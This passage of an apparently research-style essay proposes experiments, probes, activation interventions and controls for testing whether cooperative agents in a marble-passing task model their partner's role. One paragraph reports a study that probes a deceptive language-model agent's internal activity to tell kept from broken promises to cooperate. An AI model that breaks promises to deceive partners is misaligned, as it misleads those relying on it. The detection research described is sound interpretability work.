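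The improvements were small. With one video model, the share of clips in which every teammate's location was correct rose from 16.9% to 18.1%. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 1.45 percentage points, but some results got worse. The average change across all scores for which higher is better, counting losses as negative, is a gain of only about 0.8 points. The method helped most when the network had one or two players' views, and helped less as it received more of the team's views.

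Hans, Wang and Ustun (2026), in *Egocentric Team AI*, propose using the method to train agents that act, in an environment based on the game Doom. They argue that agents have less need to represent the team when a central value estimator has access to everyone's information during training. This is plausible, because the estimator can take the whole team into account while each agent learns only how to respond to its own view. The paper reports no results from reinforcement learning.

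Alignment could also make roles harder to learn. It rewards teammates for having similar representations, but the players in roles A and B need different information to decide what to do next. If their representations became identical, they might contain the marble's position and the stage of the episode, but not which player had which job. The network might also make teammates' representations match by encoding something trivial that they all see, such as a clock. A bird's-eye representation would have to include both what the teammates share and how their roles differ.

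### When a narrow solution is enough

Some agents, such as one that always plays role B with the same reliable partner, will never need to know both sides of a task. Broader training is worth the cost only if

p · L > C

where p is the chance that the role or partner will change before anyone can retrain the agent, L is the reward the agent would lose as a result, and C is the extra cost of broader training, including any loss of performance in the usual role. With a 1% chance of a change that would cost 500 apples, for instance, broader training is worth at most five apples. For an agent that never changes roles or partners, p is zero.

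These changes to training can have considerable drawbacks. Agents that infer goals by running their own policies take longer to train because they must search for their partner's goal at every step. Some methods also require a whole population of training partners. According to *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), a method that made agents more robust in a game of tag slightly reduced their performance in training. Agents trained in the usual way did well with their original partner but much worse when their partner or the runner they were chasing changed.

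Specialising can also improve performance. When Jha and colleagues gave their agents another 100 million steps of training in one kitchen, the agents did better there with new partners but worse in other new kitchens. In a study with 80 people, agents trained specifically for the test kitchen with a method called E3T scored higher than agents trained in varied kitchens. But people rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Which agent is better therefore depends on whether the designers care more about the score or the human partner's experience.

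The trade-off is not inevitable. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, agents trained with varied kitchens and partners outperformed specialists in five standard kitchens, even though only the specialists had trained in those kitchens. But the test used new partners, so it does not show that a specialist would do worse with the one partner it was trained for.

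Knowing role A would do little to help an agent in role B of MarblePass, even if a normally reliable partner broke down, because the agent could not cross the fence to take over. The agent would benefit more from recognising that the marble was not coming and, if the designers had provided a way, calling for help, as the children did when Warneken and colleagues interrupted their games.

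## Which experiments could show that an agent models the whole interaction?

An agent that called for help when the marble failed to arrive would resemble the children in the interrupted games, but a simple timer could produce the same call. A test is informative only if an egocentric agent and a bird's-eye agent would behave differently in it, and if the experimenter rules out other reasons for the difference.

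The table lists behavioural tests for MarblePass. In each, the agent has trained in role B.

| Change | Measure | Egocentric agent | Bird's-eye agent | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves to role A without further training | Success in the first episodes | No better than an agent trained without a partner | Better at once | Old habits happen to suit the new role, or hide knowledge of it |
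| Agent moves to role A and keeps learning | Steps until it masters role A | No faster than the control | Faster | The groups differ in practice or habits |
| Partner stops, and a gate to its side opens | Whether the agent goes through and passes the marble itself | Waits or wanders | Makes the missing push | The agent heads for any marble it can reach |
| Partner is late | How much later the agent starts | Keeps to its usual schedule, or waits for the marble | Follows the partner's progress | The partner's position works as a clock |
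| Partner is unfamiliar and passes the marble along a different row | Where the agent waits | Reacts once the marble arrives | Works out the row from the partner's approach | The agent remembers where earlier marbles arrived |
| Agent moves to role A, and a wall blocks one row on the partner's side | The row the agent chooses for its first pass | Either row | The row the partner can use | The agent avoids all walls |
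| Agent watches two others play, then joins | Steps until it masters each role | No gain over watching marbles roll by themselves | Gain in both roles | The agent copies movements |

### Switching sides

The most direct experiment is to test an agent in a new role without further training, but this works only if the agent can already act from its new position. The agents in the Help study could not, so their low scores were weak evidence about what they knew. In MarblePass, experimenters could let every agent practise alone on the left side, walking to apples and pushing marbles around without sending one across the fence. An agent that understood the task would then have all the skills it needed for role A.

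Success would still need to be compared with a control. If the machine lies to the right of both starting positions, an agent that has learned to push marbles towards the machine will also push them in the correct direction in role A. Agents from the asocial version would have learned the same behaviour, so only a higher success rate than theirs would be evidence for a bird's-eye view.

Exchanging role labels is a different test from exchanging roles. The 0% success rate of *MAWAM* with swapped labels shows that the network is sensitive to its labels, but not whether it can reverse roles.

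The researchers left each arm in its old position and also scored the result by the original criteria, which might not have counted a job done by the other arm. A fair test would move the label, viewpoint and starting position together, and give credit for completing the task regardless of which arm did which job.

Other results in the same paper also suggest that the labels matter. In Camera Alignment, two arms lift a camera and a third holds up the meat. When the researchers trained a network with one label for all the arms, it succeeded in 8 of 100 episodes. It lifted the camera in 74 episodes but the meat in only 8. When only the two camera holders shared a label, the success rate was 100%. The network can evidently use a label to mark a job that two arms share, which is compatible with either an egocentric or a bird's-eye representation.

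### A late or mistaken partner

*MAWAM* also includes a delay test, in which four arms pass a shoe down a line. At the second handover, the researchers held the giving arm still for 16 steps (0.8 seconds) after it had let go of the shoe, and measured how much later the receiving arm started to move than in the same episode without the hold. The receiving arm would start about 16 steps later if it waited for the giver's next movement, and no later if it kept to a fixed schedule.

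The median delay was 12 steps, compared with six in a version of the network where the arms could not exchange information. The full network succeeded in 99% of the delayed episodes and the restricted one in 44%, but this gap has little to do with the delay, because the rates were 95% and 39% without the delay. The relevant evidence is the starting times, which show that the receiver's timing depended on what the giver was doing.

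This does not show that the receiver understands the giver's job. The receiver may have been waiting for the space around the shoe to clear, in which case it would have waited just as long for any moving object in the way. A control could test this by replacing the giver, after the release, with an object that blocks the same space for the same time. One network also plans the movements of all four arms together, so the receiver does not have to infer the giver's plans.

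Timing alone is a weak test if the partner always does the same thing. In *Be My Eye* (2026), two robots alternate between leading and following. The leader picks up a marker of a given colour, and the follower has to respond to both the colour and the leader's progress. Robots that had learned the task's structure and approximate timing could not do this reliably without information about the leader's target and progress. This suggests varying both when and where the partner passes the marble in MarblePass. Since the robots practised both roles and their networks shared information directly, the experiment does not show what a robot learns about leading by following.

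Kovač and colleagues also tested agents with a partner that could give wrong information. The partner named the colour of the correct object after eye contact, but beforehand it named one of the two colours at random. An agent that understood when its partner was addressing it would ignore the early word. The agents failed to master the task, although similar agents had done well without the misleading words. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the random word was too tempting because it was correct half the time. An agent could also have succeeded by following the simple rule "use the last colour named after looking at the partner" without understanding why it works.

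### Hiding or changing the partner

Experimenters can test whether an agent uses information about its partner at all by removing the partner from its input. Kovač and colleagues did this in the game where the agent may eat an apple only while its partner is not looking. Their "invisible peer" group, which never saw the partner, shows how well an agent can do without social information. Such an agent might still succeed sometimes, for instance by guessing that an apple surrounded by obstacles is probably out of the partner's sight. Agents that saw the partner did better than this group, both in an open room and in one with obstacles. A "no peer" group, which had nobody to hide from, showed the best performance that could be expected.

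Training a separate group with the partner hidden is better than deleting the partner at test time, when a network that has always seen a partner may fail because the input is unfamiliar. In MarblePass, however, an agent in role B can get every apple without looking at its partner, so a hidden-partner group would probably score about as well as a standard one. Similar scores would show that the agents do not need to see the partner, but the standard agents might still have learned something by seeing it.

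Testing with unfamiliar partners can distinguish an egocentric agent from a bird's-eye agent only if the partners differ in a way that changes the agent's best action. If a new partner also delivers the marble reliably, both agents will do well. Mon-Williams and colleagues introduced a relevant difference by testing agents with partners that worked at new speeds.

A more precise method compares what an agent does in the same situation with different partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* paired an Overcooked agent with partners taken from early, middle and late stages of training. For a given state s of the kitchen, the dependence of the agent's action A on the partner's stage Z is

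I(A; Z | s) = Σ ⅓ · π(a | s, z) · log[ π(a | s, z) / π̄(a | s) ], summed over all a and z

where π(a | s, z) is how often the agent chooses action a with a partner from stage z, and π̄ is the average over the three stages. If the partner's stage makes no difference, the result is zero. In one example, the agent tended to move away from a poorly trained partner. With a well-trained one, it preferred to put its onion in the right-hand pot, which the researchers explain by its expecting the partner to add an onion there too.

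Because the kitchen is the same in each comparison, the difference must come from what the agent remembers of the episode. An agent with no memory would score zero apart from sampling error. But the agent might remember only that its partner has been getting in the way, and it could follow a rule for avoiding clumsy partners without knowing what their job is.

### Changing only the partner's part

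The wall test in the table comes closest to the top of the ladder of partner knowledge, because the agent must use what it learned in one role to make a decision in the other. Suppose an agent in role B has learned that it cannot push a marble along a row with a wall in it. Experimenters then move it to role A, where it can pass the marble along either of two rows with equal ease, and put a wall in one row on the partner's side. An agent that represents the purpose of its pass should choose the clear row on its first attempt. An egocentric agent has no reason to prefer either row until it has seen some passes fail.

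An agent might also choose the clear row because it has learned to keep marbles away from walls. The experimenters could test this by adding rooms where the wall is just as visible but does not obstruct the partner, for example because it is behind the machine. A bird's-eye agent would then have no preference between the rows. The first choice matters most, because an egocentric agent would learn which row works after a few rewards.

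If an agent watches others do the task before it joins in, experimenters can test its knowledge of the interaction separately from its experience of either role. This test is hard to use with agents like those in MarblePass, because an agent that only watches receives no reward from the task and so has little to learn from. Designers could train the agent to predict what it sees, or train it across many games in which watching one round helps in the next. The control group should watch the marble make the same movements without any participants, as in the lever condition that Warren and colleagues used with chimpanzees. If the agent learns both roles faster than the control group, it may still have memorised two sequences of movements. Changing the room between watching and playing would make memorised movements less useful.

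### Reading the network across roles

Behavioural tests can miss knowledge that an agent does not use. Probes of its internal activity can detect such knowledge, but they can also find information that the agent never turned into knowledge. The usual remedy is to train a second probe of the same kind on the input alone. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with language models playing games against opponents whose strategy or type was hidden. The input-only probe did almost as well as the internal probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, a task close to counting the opponent's past moves. However, it was near chance at identifying the opponent's type, whereas the internal probe was not. The model must therefore have put information about the opponent's type into a more usable form.

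Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used a similar control to test whether a probe could detect if a deceptive agent meant to keep a promise to cooperate. They measured how often a classifier would score a randomly chosen broken promise higher than a randomly chosen kept one. The probability was 1.00 for the probe, 0.76 for a classifier given the main facts in the prompt and 0.65 for one given only the message. With shuffled labels, the probe's result fell to 0.39. However, the agent had meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises. The researchers also recorded the network's activity just as the agent was declaring its action, so the probe may have detected the coming word rather than a plan behind the promise. In MarblePass, a probe for the partner's progress should therefore use activity from well before the agent acts.

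Experimenters should also test a probe on partners absent from its training data. Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded 20 episodes with each partner in each kitchen, and used 16 to train their probes and four to test them, so every partner in the test data was also in the training data. Leaving some partners out of training would show whether the probe detects a general code for speed.

None of these controls tests whether the two roles share a representation. To test that, experimenters could train a probe on recordings of an agent in role B and test it on recordings of the same agent in role A. The agent would need practice in both roles, because a network's activity in an unfamiliar role is hard to interpret. The probe could decode whether the first push has happened, since the partner makes that push in role B and the agent makes it in role A. It should use only moments when the agent's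 current view does not reveal the answer, with as many early moments as late ones, so that it cannot succeed by tracking the marble's position or the time.

The transfer between roles can be expressed as

transfer = (accuracy in the other role − chance) / (accuracy in the same role − chance)

With hypothetical accuracies of 80% in the other role and 90% in the same role, and chance at 50%, the transfer score would be 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. An agent with two unconnected policies could have 90% accuracy within each role but a transfer score near zero, because it would encode "my partner has pushed" and "I have pushed" as separate facts. A bird's-eye agent should score much higher. A low score would be evidence against the common format that Tomasello and Moll require, although the agent could still have the information.

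High transfer in MarblePass might also occur because the probe detects a general signal that something has changed since the agent last looked. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how language models track people's false beliefs and found components that respond when a representation no longer matches the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared in tasks about outdated photographs, which involve nobody's perspective, and in tasks without natural language. To test for such a signal in MarblePass, experimenters could include episodes in which the marble rolls across by itself. A probe for the first push should not respond to these episodes.

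### Altering the partner representation

If a probe has found a direction u in the network's activity that encodes the first push, experimenters can strengthen or remove that information. With u scaled to length 1, the two changes are

h′ = h + αu and h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here h is the original activity and α is the strength of the change. Adding u should make the agent act as if the push had happened. In role B, it should prepare to receive the marble, and in role A, it should stop trying to pass the marble and go to where its apple will appear. If an agent had two unconnected policies, a direction found in role B should do nothing useful in role A. A random direction of the same length is a control, because almost any large change can disrupt a network. The direction u might also be a general signal to move on to the next step, so the marble that rolls by itself is a useful comparison here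 too.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such interventions can work in a reinforcement-learning agent, though that agent had no partner. The researchers used directions found by probes to make an agent in a box-pushing puzzle form and carry out worse plans. They also designed levels to test whether an intervention could make the agent act optimally where it normally failed. Such an improvement would be more convincing than a failure, since damaging a network rarely produces a good plan.

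With two participants, experimenters have to let the episode continue after the intervention. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history that both participants use for later decisions. For example, if an altered agent in role B walks away too early, its partner's later behaviour may change. The paper therefore removes a direction and regenerates the rest of the game, instead of checking only the next choice.

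An agent may have information about other players even if intervening on that information barely changes its actions. Sobotka and colleagues found that pushing a model's internal activity towards a particular belief changed its actions only slightly. Yet the models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had acted optimally on the beliefs that the researchers decoded. The models had useful information about their opponents but used it poorly.

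Researchers could also transplant a memory, as Wijmans and colleagues did with navigation agents. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest giving an agent the final internal state from an earlier episode to see if it adapts faster to the same partner. To test role reversal, researchers could transplant the state from role B into an agent in role A halfway through an episode. If the state describes the interaction in a form usable from either side, the agent should be able to continue the episode. As a control, they could transplant a state from a different point in the episode.

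### Do language-model agents keep a partner model?

Experimenters can ask a language model, but not a MarblePass agent, what its partner wants. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had language models negotiate over five issues, such as the terms of a job. Each side had a secret table showing how much it valued each issue. After 160 negotiations, the researchers kept the transcripts fixed and asked a model to read them and report what one negotiator wanted. They then changed one thing at a time.

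Changing the reader's own interests was the most revealing test. An uninvolved reader received the transcript and a table of its own interests. It identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's and 51.6% of the time when the tables contrasted, although the evidence about the partner was the same. A reader that kept the two points of view separate would have given the same answer both times. Rewriting the partner's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change it. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so the reader had learned something about the partner, but it also projected its own priorities onto the partner.

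A second result is less convincing. Readers predicted what the partner would say about their own top priority 72.5% of the time, even though the partner's answers were correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues infer that the agents track the conversation better than they track the partner's mind. But a single model answered all the questions for both sides, so the answers may agree because the model reads the same transcript the same way each time. Using different models for the two sides would test this. The answers are also verbal reports, which may not reflect what guided the negotiators.

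In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) separated playing well, predicting the opponent and using information about the opponent in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. The seeker wins a point by making the same choice as its opponent, and the hider by making a different one. After fine-tuning on recorded games, the small model Qwen2.5-7B improved from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A related version that also wrote out its reasoning improved in both roles too, even though it predicted the opponent's next move less accurately than always guessing 50% would have. On six recorded games, its predictions had an average squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for the constant guess.

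GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a different weakness. It could use information about its opponent's beliefs but could not reliably infer those beliefs itself. When Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent believed, it made the best choice 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. When it had to work out those beliefs from the history, its estimates were worse than a constant guess. Experiments in MarblePass could separate the same two abilities. If an agent fails in role A, experimenters could add the missing fact to its input, such as which row the partner can use, and see whether it then succeeds.

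### A protocol for the marble room

The asocial control of Kovač and colleagues removed the partner and the wait together. A better experiment would pretrain five groups and then train all of them in role A:

| Group | Pretraining | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Role B | The partner passes the marble, and the agent pushes it into the machine | The group of interest |
| Asocial | No partner, and the marble starts within reach | Controls for knowledge of the room and its objects |
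| Delayed marble | No partner, and the marble rolls in after a delay | Also controls for the habit of waiting |
| Hidden partner | Role B, but the agent's input leaves out the partner | Controls for everything in role B except seeing the partner |
| Both roles | Half the training in role A and half in role B | Shows the largest benefit one could expect |

The experimenter should copy the delays from recorded episodes of role B, so that the marble arrives when and where it did in those episodes. The delayed-marble and hidden-partner groups would then have nearly the same experience, so a large difference between them would suggest a mistake in the set-up.

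The main measure is how many steps of training in role A each group needs before it succeeds in, say, 80% of episodes. The benefit of the earlier role can be expressed as savings:

savings = (control steps − experimental steps) / control steps

Savings of 0.5 mean the experimental group needed half as many steps as the control group, and negative savings mean it needed more. In an invented example of how the choice of control affects the result, the role B group needs 2.1 million steps.

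| Control group | Steps to master role A (invented) | Savings of the role B group |
|---|---|---|
| Asocial | 2.0 million | (2.0 − 2.1) / 2.0 = −5% |
| Delayed marble | 2.5 million | (2.5 − 2.1) / 2.5 = 16% |
| Hidden partner | 2.4 million | (2.4 − 2.1) / 2.4 = 12.5% |

Adding the other two controls to the asocial one would show that the agents had learned something useful about role A, but that their habit of waiting had concealed this knowledge. With the asocial control alone, one would conclude that they had learned nothing useful about the role. If the both-roles group needed only 0.2 million steps, its savings relative to the asocial group would be 90%. The role B group would then have some useful knowledge but be far below that ceiling.

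Different hypotheses predict different patterns of savings for the role B group:

| What the agents learned in role B | Compared with asocial | Compared with delayed marble | Compared with hidden partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the partner, and no habit of waiting | About zero | About zero | About zero |
| Only a habit of waiting | Negative | About zero | About zero |
| To wait for the partner's push in particular | Negative | Negative | Negative |
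| Something useful about role A, and a habit of waiting | Positive or negative | Positive | Positive |
| A bird's-eye representation | Clearly positive | Large | Large |

Familiarity with a partner could explain even the last pattern. The role B group has already learned to cope with seeing another participant, whereas the asocial, delayed-marble and hidden-partner groups first see one in role A. Repeating the role A stage with the partner hidden from every group would test this explanation. An agent that understands role A can still pass the marble without seeing who receives it, so it should keep most of its savings. Savings that came only from familiarity with a partner should disappear.

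The groups also need comparable practice. If an episode takes 20 steps without waiting and 30 with it, three million steps contain 150,000 episodes for the asocial group but only 100,000 for the role B group. Matching the number of episodes instead would give the role B group more steps. The delayed-marble group is a better control than the asocial group because it can match the role B group on both steps and episodes. Recording when each agent first touches the marble in role A would help distinguish a lack of practice from a habit of waiting.

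Before learning role A, all groups should have pushed marbles over similar distances and from similar angles. Otherwise, one group may learn the role faster because its earlier pushes resemble the ones it now needs. Solo practice on the left side, without passing the marble across, would reduce such differences. The experimenters should also run the whole experiment in reverse, from role A to role B, where a habit of waiting would be useful.

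**Number of runs.** The required number of training runs per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical variation between runs. If runs typically vary by 0.5 million steps, the invented difference of 0.4 million between the role B and delayed-marble groups gives d = 0.8, which requires 25 runs per group. With eight runs per group, as in the original study, the experiment would reliably detect only savings of about 30%.

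These have to be separate pretraining runs, because agents with different random starting weights may learn different solutions. The 100 paired episodes in *MAWAM*'s delay test show clearly that two particular networks differ, but not how often training would produce the same difference. Xie and colleagues likewise note that their confidence intervals describe variation between matches, not between training runs. If the experimenters train each pretrained MarblePass agent in role A several times, they should average those results and count the agent once.
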